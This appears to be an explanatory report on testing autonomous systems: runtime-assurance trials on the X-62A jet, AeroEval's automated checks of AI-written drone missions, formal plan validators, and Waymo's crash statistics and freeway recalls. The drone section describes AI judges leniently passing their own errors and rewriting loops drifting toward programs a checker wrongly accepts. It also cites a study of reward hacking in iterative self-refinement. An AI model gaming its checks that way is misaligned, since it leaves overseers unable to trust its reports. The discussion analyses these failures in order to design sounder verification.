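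A gentler design reduces the AI's or pilot's control gradually instead of switching it off. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software repeatedly simulates a fallback manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, and finds the smallest margin, h, that the jet would have from any limit if the turn began now. It then mixes two commands:

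command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command, where λ = e^(−βh).

The constant β sets how sharply the fallback's share, λ, rises near a limit. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. When the margin reaches zero, λ is 1 and the fallback has full control.

In five flights and 14 test scenarios, a human pilot tried to break the limits. The software kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of a forbidden area. But the force on the jet briefly exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g, because the software's model of how the jet responds to commands was too simple. Trying to break the limits is a good test of the software, probably better than a well-behaved AI agent would be, but it covers only the kinds of attack the pilot thought of.

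### Three conditions for shortening the ladder

Runtime assurance can replace some testing of an agent or plan only if the monitor, switch and fallback have themselves gone through every stage of testing. Hobbs and colleagues sum up this requirement with the question "who checks the checker?" The fallback can itself be dangerous. For example, a faulty navigation reading could make Auto GCAS roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the equipment it depends on and does not intervene if that equipment has failed, which leaves the jet without that protection.

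The testing must also cover the aircraft as the plan will use it. A plan might have the jet carry a much heavier load than any in the fallback's tests. If the pull-up from 500 feet per second then takes nine seconds instead of six, the jet loses 2,750 feet in all. A monitor that switches at 12,000 feet would let it sink to 9,250, 750 feet below the limit. This plan takes the monitor and fallback outside the conditions of their tests, even though they may have worked perfectly for years.

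The harm must also show up in something the monitor measures, early enough for the fallback to prevent it. A plan to intercept the wrong aircraft fails this condition because the jet could follow it at a safe height, speed and g-force throughout. The Heidelberg radiation plans that aimed correctly calculated doses at the wrong region had a similar problem. The chosen limits can also leave out physical dangers. In some tests by Singletary and colleagues, the jet lost speed rapidly, and they suggest adding limits on its angles to prevent this.

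Other dangers can be measured, but not early enough to avoid them. If the 1,200 miles per hour in the dogfights was the speed at which the two jets approached each other, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. A fallback that needs a second just to level the wings would be too slow. The monitor would have to enforce a much larger distance, and a plan that requires a close pass would keep triggering it.

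Finally, the fallback needs a safe state to reach. A rover can stand still, but an aeroplane has to keep moving. Hobbs and colleagues suggest flying in circles, though this works only while there is fuel. A plan that takes an aircraft far out over the ocean with too little fuel to return may never come near an altitude limit, and circling would only delay the crash. During mid-air refuelling, a sudden roll and pull-up could cause a collision with the tanker, and Auto GCAS has a rule against activating then.

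On the X-62A, the safe state includes a trained test pilot who takes over after the jet has stabilised. The pilot can land the jet, deal with a second problem or decide to end the flight. An uncrewed aircraft would need another way to do these things. The Air Force seems to treat that difference as a reason for more testing. In Kohler's account, a laboratory official describes digital tests, then X-62A flights to explore new behaviour, then uncrewed flights "for final validation".

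When all three conditions hold, a team can reasonably drop a stage whose main purpose is to protect the aircraft from the software. It still needs the stages that test whether the software does its job, because an agent that triggers a safety trip on every flight is useless even if it is safe.

This matters more for a one-off plan than it did for the X-62A's agents. The X-62A flights were tests, so an interrupted one still produced data for the next version. Limiting the damage made failure tolerable because the team could fly again. If the monitor interrupts a one-off plan, the aircraft survives but the task goes undone, and there may be no second attempt. Likewise, the single command that could shut down the Remote Agent protected the probe but not the experiment.

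### Live sensors in 2026

The Test Pilot School next changed the information the AI received. In April 2026 it fitted the X-62A with an infrared sensor pod and let an agent use the live data to intercept a real T-38 jet. The X-62A made 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The company doesn't say how many attempts there were, so we can't calculate a success rate. Even if there were only 27 attempts, all independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, and repeated intercepts of the same type of aircraft are unlikely to be fully independent.

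Integrating the agents with the jet and testing them on the ground took three months. That excludes some development work, such as building the sensor and the company's system for generating agents. Kohler adds in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the school ran a second set of tests in parallel, which included stricter safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits their users set.

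Three months is fast for a new sensor on a fighter, but much longer than the few hours an update took in 2022. Those updates changed the agent but not its inputs. A live sensor adds connections for engineers to check and new ways to fail. Search notes that infrared sensors can lose a target that doesn't stand out against the sky. An agent that then follows a false target may stay within every limit on the jet's own movement, so the safety trips can't replace testing the sensor and the agent together.

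A related programme is now moving AI agents to ordinary F-16s. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown an F-16 fitted with a kit that controls the jet without changing its core software. A pilot still sits in the cockpit and can retake control with a switch.

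## AI-written drone missions: automated stages for every plan

A monitor like the X-62A's can stop an aircraft from crashing, but it can't detect whether the aircraft is doing the right job. A one-off plan may get no second attempt, so it helps to check this before take-off. *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) describes software that tries to do this for drones. It runs every program an AI model writes through a short series of automatic tests, ending with a simulated flight, and sends any program that fails back to the model for rewriting.

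The programs come from AeroGen, an earlier system from the same institute in Bangalore. A user describes a mission in four to seven lines of English. AeroGen adds information about the drone, the commands it accepts and the area it will fly over. An AI model then turns all this into a program of up to about 400 lines.

### From the code to the flown path

AeroEval first parses the program to find errors that would stop it from running. It then checks the program's commands against a list of those the drone offers, because AI models sometimes invent plausible-looking commands. Ordinary software checks the names, and an AI model judges whether the commands are in a sensible order. Next, an AI model compares the program with the user's request. This might reveal, for example, that a delivery program leaves out a stop or the trip home.

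A program that passes these checks flies a simulated drone in Gazebo, a physics simulator. For navigation tasks with only one correct path, AeroEval checks whether the drone came within two metres of each point on it. Most useful missions allow many good paths, so an AI model judges the flight. The model receives the request, the program, descriptions of the drone and its surroundings, and the flown path as a list of positions, headings and hovering times.

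When a program fails, AeroEval sends the planner a record of the stage, the fault, the evidence and a suggested correction. The planner then writes a new program. This program starts again from the first check because a change of route can introduce a coding error. If 15 programs fail, AeroEval refers the mission to a person.

*AeroGen* (Astu and Simmhan, 2026) gives the full request for one delivery mission. The drone must leave a depot and visit three places while avoiding obstacles. At each stop it descends to one metre and hovers for ten seconds, as if dropping off a package. It then returns to the depot, or does so early if its battery is running out.

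Suppose the planner writes a program that flies the drone straight from each stop to the next. The program passes every code check because it parses, uses real commands and includes all three stops, the hovering, the return and the battery rule. In the simulator, however, the drone hits a building. When Astu and colleagues relied on the code checks alone, this happened in eight of ten delivery runs.

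The code checks were unlikely to catch this. The AI model that compares the program with the request doesn't get the description of the surroundings, so it can't detect that a building is in the way. The path checker gets that description and can report to the planner which part of the route to change.

### 17 successes in 50, then 44

The main experiment covered five types of mission, with ten runs of each. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from 2025, wrote the programs and ran the AI checks. Without AeroEval, the planner had one attempt per run and succeeded in 17 of 50 runs. With AeroEval and up to 15 attempts per run, it succeeded in 44. The columns on failed programs in this table are calculated from Astu and colleagues' reported counts.

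| Mission | Successful runs, one attempt | Successful runs, with AeroEval | Programs written | Failed code checks | Failed in simulation | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 60 | 35 | 12 | 13 |
| Farm survey | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 75 | 39 | 27 | 9 |
| Cable inspection | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Radio-tower inspection | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 128 | 58 | 64 | 6 |
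| Search and track | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 19 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 17 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 293 | 142 | 103 | 48 |

Of the 293 programs, 151 passed the code checks and 48 met all the criteria. Elsewhere, the paper reports 44 accepted programs, one for each successful run, and doesn't explain the difference.

The comparison between 17 and 44 mixes the effect of the checks with the effect of more attempts. The two are hard to separate because extra attempts are of little use unless something can pick out the good program. Results also improved with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 21 successful runs to 47.

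Astu and colleagues also tested each half of AeroEval separately, allowing four programs per run. The success rate was 44% with the code checks alone and 56% with only the simulated flight and its path checker. With code checks alone, eight deliveries, all ten farm surveys and all ten tower inspections failed, while every cable inspection and search succeeded. Code checks were therefore enough when a mission's faults were in the code, but helped very little when the faults were in the route. Simulation alone left some faults in the code, with invalid commands in four of the ten search runs.

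With both halves, the reported rate is 88%, also with a limit of four programs. That figure is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the ten tower runs used 128 programs. Four of those runs failed after 15 programs each, so the other six used 68 in total, and at most two of the six could have finished within four. By the same arithmetic, at most 36 of the 50 runs across all five missions (72%) could have succeeded within four programs. The separate test used new runs, which may have gone better, but the 88% may instead come from the experiment that allowed 15 attempts. If so, combining the two halves helped less than reported.

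Speed is the clearest advantage. Successful runs took from about 115 seconds for a search to 2.4 hours for a tower inspection, including simulation. Each attempt cost about 3 cents in AI fees with o3-mini and 7 to 14 cents with Gemini. Even the slowest missions took far less than the 600 hours of a full test ladder and needed no human tester. A drone operator can usually wait 2.4 hours, but a patient on a treatment table could not.

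### Three bad flights in twelve

Astu and colleagues tested the path checker by comparing its verdicts on 15 flights with those of experts. The checker accepted all three flights the experts had accepted, but it also accepted three of the 12 they had rejected, a false acceptance rate of 25%. With so few flights, the true rate could be from about 5% to 57%.

The following illustration shows what a rate of 25% could mean. Imagine that a person has correctly sorted the 151 programs that passed the code checks into 48 good ones and 103 bad ones. A checker then accepts every good program and a quarter of the bad ones. The accepted programs would be

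48 good + 0.25 × 103 ≈ 26 bad,

so about 35% of them would be bad. At a false acceptance rate of 5% the share would be about a tenth, and at 57% more than half.

The share of AeroEval's accepted programs that are actually good is unknown. Astu and colleagues count a run as successful when AeroEval's own checkers accept a program, so 88% is an acceptance rate, and some of the accepted programs may be bad. The tower inspections show how wide the uncertainty is. The path checker rejected 64 of their flights and accepted six. If the rejections were right and all six accepted flights were bad, the checker still accepted only 6 of 70 bad flights, or 9%. That would be much better than 25%, yet every accepted tower program would be bad, because good ones were so rare.

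How far users can trust an accepted program therefore depends on the planner as well as the checker. If the planner wrote 95 good programs for every five bad ones, and the checker missed a quarter of the bad ones, only 1.3% of accepted programs would be bad. Newer planners may be closer to that ratio. In the AeroGen experiments, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each succeeded at the first attempt in all 25 runs, while o3-mini succeeded in 64%. If the runs were independent, 25 successes would put the failure rate below about 11%, but they covered only five missions, each run five times.

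Running the same checker again wouldn't help much. Astu and colleagues ran it three times on each of the 15 flights, and it gave the same verdict every time on 14 of them, so a majority vote would repeat most of its mistakes.

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Gemini disagreed with o3-mini on only two of the 15 flights, so it must also have accepted at least one of the three bad flights that o3-mini accepted. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured such overlap among ten AI judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones. The correction is the same as for several radiotherapy plans from one patient: 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

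The overlap is likely to be greatest when a model judges its own work, as o3-mini did in AeroEval. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six fairly small AI models that answered questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, every model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models also accepted wrong answers from other models more often when the two models were more alike.

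Astu and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They gave the writer and the checkers different instructions and evidence, which should help, since the path checker has evidence from the flight that the writer didn't have. But if o3-mini misreads the description of a building when it plans the route, it may make the same mistake when it judges the flight.

### Rewriting until something passes

Rewriting gives a bad program more chances to get through. Suppose a planner finds a mission difficult, so that only 10% of its programs are good. The checker can see the fault in three-quarters of the bad ones and is blind to it in the rest. Each new program then has one of three fates:

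| Program | Share of programs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | Accepted |
| Bad, with a fault the checker sees | 67.5% | Rejected and rewritten |
| Bad, with a fault the checker misses | 22.5% | Accepted |

The checker accepts a program in 32.5% of runs with one attempt and in 99.7% of runs with 15 independent attempts. In both cases, 69% of the accepted programs are bad. The extra attempts don't make an accepted program any more trustworthy, and they nearly eliminate the runs in which the system gives up and calls a person.

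In practice, the planner learns from each rejection, so its attempts aren't independent. That can raise the share of good programs, and probably did in AeroEval. But the feedback covers only faults the checker detects. A planner that corrects these may end up with a good program, or with one whose only remaining faults are those the checker misses. Repeated rewriting can therefore select for programs the checker wrongly passes, even without any attempt to deceive it.

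*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the effect of blind retries on programming problems. The researchers had AI models write many solutions, kept those that passed a basic set of tests, and then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on them. Weaker models more often produced solutions that passed the basic tests but failed the hidden ones. Some weak models could therefore never match a single attempt by a strong one, however many times they tried. When the researchers penalized accepting a bad solution, the best limit on attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero. AeroEval allows 15 attempts, and the missions that use most of them are those where good programs are rarest.

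Jin and colleagues tracked their medical models through five rounds of feedback and correction. Depending on the question set, 67% to 96% of the answers that were wrong at the start were still wrong at the end and had been approved by the checker. At most 6% became right. The models were small and the images difficult, so these percentages don't apply to drones. But they show that a feedback loop can end up approving an error instead of correcting it.

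An older experiment shows the same problem with a graded score. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 revised essays five times using its own marks and comments. Its marks rose well above those of human readers, who thought the final revision made the essays worse. The gap was smaller with GPT-4 and became statistically insignificant when the writer and judge saw different amounts of the earlier discussion. This supports AeroEval's choice to give the writer and judge different evidence.

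Rewriting can also spoil a good plan if the checker wrongly rejects it. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, model this with two probabilities: α, that a rewrite fixes a bad plan, and β, that it damages a good one. If Q is the share of plans that are good, then rewriting all of them gives

new Q = Q × (1 − β) + (1 − Q) × α.

Repeated rewriting moves Q, the share of good programs, towards α ÷ (α + β), where α is the chance that a rewrite fixes a bad program and β is the chance that it breaks a good one. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.1, that limit is 75%. At those rates, rewriting every program helps a planner whose first drafts are good 60% of the time, but one whose drafts are good 90% of the time drops to 84% after one round. AeroEval rewrites only the programs its checkers reject, so the damage depends on how often they reject good ones. The path checker rejected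 none of the three good flights in its test, but three flights are too few to establish that rate.

One remedy, based on the hidden tests in Stroebl and colleagues' experiment, is for AeroEval to hold back a different checker, run it once on the program it is about to approve, and never send the findings to the planner. The planner then could not adapt to the errors that checker misses. A rejection should go to a person, because using it to start another round of rewriting would weaken this protection.

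Developers also need to test the checker on the programs it will check in use. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), a study of AI systems that edit code for drawings, recommends evaluating checkers inside the rewriting loop, where a false acceptance stops the rewriting too early. AeroEval tested the path checker's verdicts on 15 labelled flights, outside such a loop. A more useful test would have experts review a sample of the programs accepted after one, five and ten rewrites, to see whether the later ones are worse.

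### Three flights in an open field

Astu and colleagues then flew three of the accepted programs on a real drone, a small DJI Tello. The missions were a delivery, a farm survey and a search for a person in a high-visibility vest. An expert reviewed each program first and supervised the flight. All three flights succeeded without intervention.

Three successes rule out only failure rates above about 63%. The expert's review also makes it impossible to credit the automatic stages alone.

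The conditions were also easy. The drone flew in an open field about 100 metres across, where it could hardly fly into a building, the most common fault of the delivery programs. The team shortened the routes because of the Tello's small battery. In similar field trials for AeroGen, the delivery route was 42 metres long and the drone flew at 0.25 metres per second, compared with 600 metres at 2 metres per second in simulation. There was no real tower inspection, which was the hardest mission in the simulator.

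The flights show that the commands work on a real drone and that its camera can find a person in a vest. But the simulated aircraft was a different model of drone, so the flights are weak evidence that the simulator predicts how a particular drone will fly. To test this, the team would need to fly the same route in the simulator and in the real world and measure the difference, in wind and near obstacles as well as in calm, open air.

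### Checkers with a proof

Researchers in automated planning have long used a much simpler kind of checker. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) describes a language in which a domain model lists what each action requires and what it changes. In one example, a truck can drive between two cities only if it is in the first city, the route is open to it and it has fuel. Driving moves the truck to the second city and uses one unit of fuel.

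A plan validator checks a plan one action at a time. For example, suppose a truck in Rome has one unit of fuel and must reach Paris. If the plan goes through Berlin, the validator confirms that the truck can leave Rome, then records it as being in Berlin with no fuel. The next drive needs fuel, so the validator rejects the plan. If the plan is to drive directly to Paris, every condition holds and the truck ends in the right place, so the validator accepts the plan. A validator can be much simpler than a planner because it doesn't have to search for a plan or judge whether one looks sensible.

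Validators become more complicated when actions take time and overlap. They must check, for instance, that a lift's doors stay shut throughout a move and that simultaneous actions don't interfere with each other. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022) point out in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* that VAL, the validator used in most planning competitions, is hard to inspect for errors, which undermines the reason for having a separate checker.

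They therefore wrote a short mathematical definition of a valid plan and built a validator to match it. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof, to prove that the validator accepts a plan exactly when it meets the definition. The proof doesn't cover the code that reads the plan from a file, so users still have to trust that part. The validator gave the same results as VAL in every test and never took more than a second.

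A checker like this never accepts a plan that is invalid according to the domain model, however many plans the planner tries. But if the model lists a route to Paris that a landslide has blocked, the validator will accept that route every time. Rewriting can still select for errors in the model, because a planner that tries many routes is likely to find a shortcut that the model wrongly includes.

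This kind of validator also requires a list of defined actions. AeroGen's programs contain loops and react to camera images, so somebody would have to translate them first. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty by having an AI model write farm robots' missions in a restricted format that software can convert automatically. A mission might send the robot to the northernmost tree to measure the temperature, then have it measure carbon dioxide if the reading is below 30°C or take a thermal picture otherwise.

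A second AI model, which doesn't see the mission, turns the farmer's request into a formal rule about which tasks must happen and in what order. The model checker SPIN then searches for any path through the mission that breaks the rule. Because an AI model wrote the rule, the rule itself could be wrong, so a third model from a different company checks whether sample sequences that the rule allows fit the request.

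Zuzuárregui and Carpin tried 14 requests five times each, and 63 of the 70 attempts succeeded. The system detected 16 conflicts between its parts and resolved ten. It did worst on vaguely worded requests, two of which succeeded only twice each in five attempts. A formal check helps least with such requests, because the hard part is deciding what the user meant.

One farmer asked the robot to plant a 300-foot row in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet. The models had the field's dimensions, but the robot would have had to leave the field to carry out the mission. The results list what appears to be the same request as a success in all five attempts, with no conflicts. The formal rule specified the order of the tasks but did not require the robot to stay inside the field, so SPIN could not detect the problem.

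*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a longer list of rules helps. Its system checks household robots' plans against safety rules, such as one against putting metal in a microwave, and explains each violation to the planner. With only the rules that an AI model had drafted from safety documents and a person had approved, 11% of plans still led to hazardous actions. The figure was 1% with only the rules written by hand, and zero with both sets. The logic was the same each time, so the difference came from what the rules covered.

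The zero also depended on a description of each room that people had checked by hand. When the system produced the description from images, it was only about 76% accurate. When the researchers gave it contradictory or incomplete descriptions, such as an object made of both plastic and metal, it asked questions. But a bottle of bleach missing from the description creates no contradiction for it to ask about. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, call this difference between the model and the world an "abstraction gap", and note that a formally verified plan can still lead to unsafe physical contact.

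AeroEval could use exact checks for part of its work without proving anything about a whole mission. Its path checker receives the drone's positions as numbers but the buildings as text, so an AI model has to judge whether the drone hit a building. If the buildings were also given as coordinates, a short geometric calculation could find every recorded path that passes through one. The calculation would be wrong only if the map or the recorded path was wrong, and the planner couldn't pass it by exploiting flaws in an AI model's judgement. AeroEval could then reserve the AI model for questions that are harder to write as a formula, such as whether the drone searched the field sensibly.

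## Driverless cars: trusting a planner on its record

AeroEval can take minutes or hours to check a drone mission before take-off, but a driverless car has only a fraction of a second to check each plan. The car's planner uses the latest sensor readings to write a trajectory, which sets the car's positions and speeds for the next few seconds. The car follows only the first part before the planner replaces it with a new one. At 20 trajectories a second, a half-hour ride takes 36,000. Nobody can review them one by one, so nearly all the evidence has to be about the planner rather than individual trajectories.

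Much of the public evidence comes from Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet. Its cars carry passengers in 15 US cities with nobody at the wheel.

### From simulation to city streets

Waymo says on its safety data website that it tests every candidate software release against acceptance criteria. The results form part of a safety case, a formal argument that the system is safe enough to drive without a human driver.

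Some tests recreate real events in simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver at a time with its software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second result is more informative, because many crashes start with speeding or drunk driving, which software avoids without any special skill. But it depends on a guess about how the other driver would have responded once the simulated car did something the original driver didn't. Engineers can also invent scenarios, but these tests cover only the situations they think of.

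Waymo also compares its software's ability to avoid collisions with that of a sober human driver who is watching the hazard. That is a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or distracted.

Waymo runs closed-course trials and then phased tests on public roads whenever it expands, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Companies normally begin road tests with a trained driver who can take over.

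Shadow mode is poorly suited to testing a planner of this kind. Suppose the old planner keeps the car in its lane while the new one, running in the background, would have overtaken. Within a second or two, the car is somewhere the new planner would not have put it. The log records the disagreement but can't show how overtaking would have gone. Shadow mode works better for a safety monitor, because a good monitor rarely intervenes, so the car mostly follows a path the monitor would have allowed. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) presents a monitor for a driverless race car and recommends "no-fire tests", which run the monitor in shadow mode on the vehicle.

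Even after approval, the cars drive only in certain places and conditions. For example, Waymo offered freeway rides in only some of its cities, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. This form of limited live use lets the company add new kinds of situation a few at a time.

### The arithmetic of 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are safe. Both worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* summarises their best-known result. Human drivers in the United States had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 3/n bound, with miles in place of runs, gives the distance n that a driverless fleet must cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate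 is no worse:

n ≈ 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Quartz (2026) put the total at over 220 million in March, so the fleet was adding up to 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it probably passed 275 million in early July.

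But the calculation holds only if nobody has died. Waymo reports deaths together with serious injuries, because it considers its mileage still too low for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone. Its figures imply three crashes in the combined category. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million. The human figure is also an imperfect comparison, because it covers all American roads, while Waymo has driven mainly on city streets.

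Counting trajectories instead of miles wouldn't help. At an average of 20 miles per hour and 20 trajectories a second, Waymo's record would contain nearly a trillion of them. But two trajectories generated a twentieth of a second apart are almost the same plan for almost the same situation, so they are far from independent trials. Miles aren't fully independent either, because the cars drive the same streets every day.

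Evidence about injuries accumulates much faster than evidence about deaths. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have an estimated 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, about 350 times the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. A fleet could match that standard with 800,000 injury-free miles. So Waymo can already make a strong statistical claim about injuries, but a much weaker one about deaths.

### How Waymo compared its cars with people

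Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The totals in the first three rows of this table are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
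| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The Waymo column comes from crash reports that the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It includes crashes that were other drivers' fault. The human column comes from police records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy central streets have more crashes.

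NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo also raises the human crash figure to account for them. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, and crash rates are generally higher late at night.

The large reduction in serious injuries is based on only three crashes. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three extends to almost nine, and even that many would be a reduction of about 85%.

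An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the general finding. It covered about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, and Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that it found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own figures for Austin, which run to June 2026, show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two studies measured different things over different periods, so both may be right. But the institute's overall figure does not show the worse result in Austin.

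### Closed lanes on the freeway

None of this evidence covered freeways. In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that construction crews had closed. Waymo's recall filings, published by NHTSA, describe the spring incidents in detail. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026) covers a flooded road, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) covers construction zones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* describe the autumn events.

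| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures |
| 20 April | An empty car detected flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going | Waymo kept its cars off faster roads where and when flooding was likely |
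| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software from 16 June and resumed from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes | See next row |
| 9 November and the days after | Three cars entered a closure on Highway 101; another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic | California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide |

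California's motor vehicle department called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action in May. The ban remains until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on one in late November. The second recall it describes came after a collision at an intersection, where a Waymo car was following an officer's directions and something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November.

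Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. The incidents would therefore add nothing to the injury count even if the comparison included freeways, although the cars avoided causing harm by luck.

A rough calculation shows how an average can hide such a problem. If the fleet was still driving about 4 million miles a week, the 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November happened over about 22 million miles, or one every 2 million miles. The important figure for a construction crew is how often a car that reaches a closure drives into it, which could be high even if incidents per mile are rare. Waymo hasn't published the number of closures its cars handled correctly, so nobody outside the company can work this out. The 82% is good news for pedestrians in San Francisco, but it is very little help in judging the risk to crews repairing Highway 101 at night.

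The record also contains few examples of any one rare situation. One that comes up once in a million miles would appear only about 271 times, too few to rule out a failure rate of 1%.

The cause of the May incidents suggests why good performance in ordinary traffic didn't carry over. Waymo found that the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Moving away from a hazard is usually sensible, but it is dangerous when the car moves into a lane that is empty because people are working there.

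Waymo first responded to both the flood and the closures by narrowing where its cars could drive. The Deep Space 1 board similarly restricted a scenario instead of approving a late software change. Such restrictions are sound when somebody can recognise the risky tasks beforehand. Freeways are easy to identify on a map, and a weather forecast gives some warning of floods, but an officer directing traffic could be at any intersection.

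### What a new release inherits

Waymo's comparison combines the miles from all its software releases, because any one release would have too few for firm conclusions. The combined record is a reasonable basis for estimating how many injuries the cars have prevented so far, but it is weaker evidence about the next release, as a fault from 2025 shows.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an older feature that kept Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 didn't change this feature, but it changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing and children might have been crossing.

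The fault arose from combining the new prediction method with an older feature that had worked well with the old predictions, so testing the new method alone might not have revealed it. After a change to prediction, engineers therefore need to rerun the tests of every behaviour that uses predictions, which in a car is nearly all of them. Simulation makes this practical because engineers can repeat the same scenarios on each release, which they can't do with road miles, and add a new scenario whenever they find a fault.

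Road use did reveal the fault, but slowly. The first known incident was on 22 September. When NHTSA opened an investigation into a Waymo car that had driven around a stopped school bus, it noted that the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week and concluded that there had probably been earlier incidents of the same kind. Waymo's engineers traced the cause in October. On 30 October the company decided not to wait for its next regular release. It validated a fix, then installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. By then police had issued 12 citations, and nobody had been hurt.

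The August release was in wide use for about seven weeks, or 14 million miles, before the fix. Even if nobody died in that time, the 95% upper limit on its death rate would be about 21 per 100 million miles, nearly 20 times the human rate. Injury crashes are more informative, since 14 million miles would produce about nine at Waymo's usual rate and about 53 with human drivers. A release that had injury crashes as often as human drivers do would therefore stand out within weeks, but a fault that appears only around school buses would not.

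A more generous method starts from the confidence that earlier tests have justified. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list by a researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem, points out that nobody builds a driverless car without taking precautions, so the miles should add to that prior confidence. Suppose that tests justify 90% confidence that a release matches the human death rate, and the only alternative is that it is ten times as deadly. After 14 million miles without a death, confidence rises to about 97%. If the alternative is that the release is only twice as deadly, confidence rises to just 91%. Road miles can quickly rule out a release that is far deadlier than human drivers, but they add little evidence about smaller differences, and earlier tests still have to justify the initial 90%.

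The researcher also notes that such calculations are a best case because they assume that nothing changes. Relying on miles from earlier releases also assumes that the new release is at least as good as the old one. Waymo's record gives some reason to doubt this, even for releases meant to fix a fault. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the company said the fix was complete. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's response that it has had no school-bus citations since March. Later violations may also have had a different cause. But for both school buses and closed lanes, incidents of the same general kind continued after Waymo announced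 a fix.

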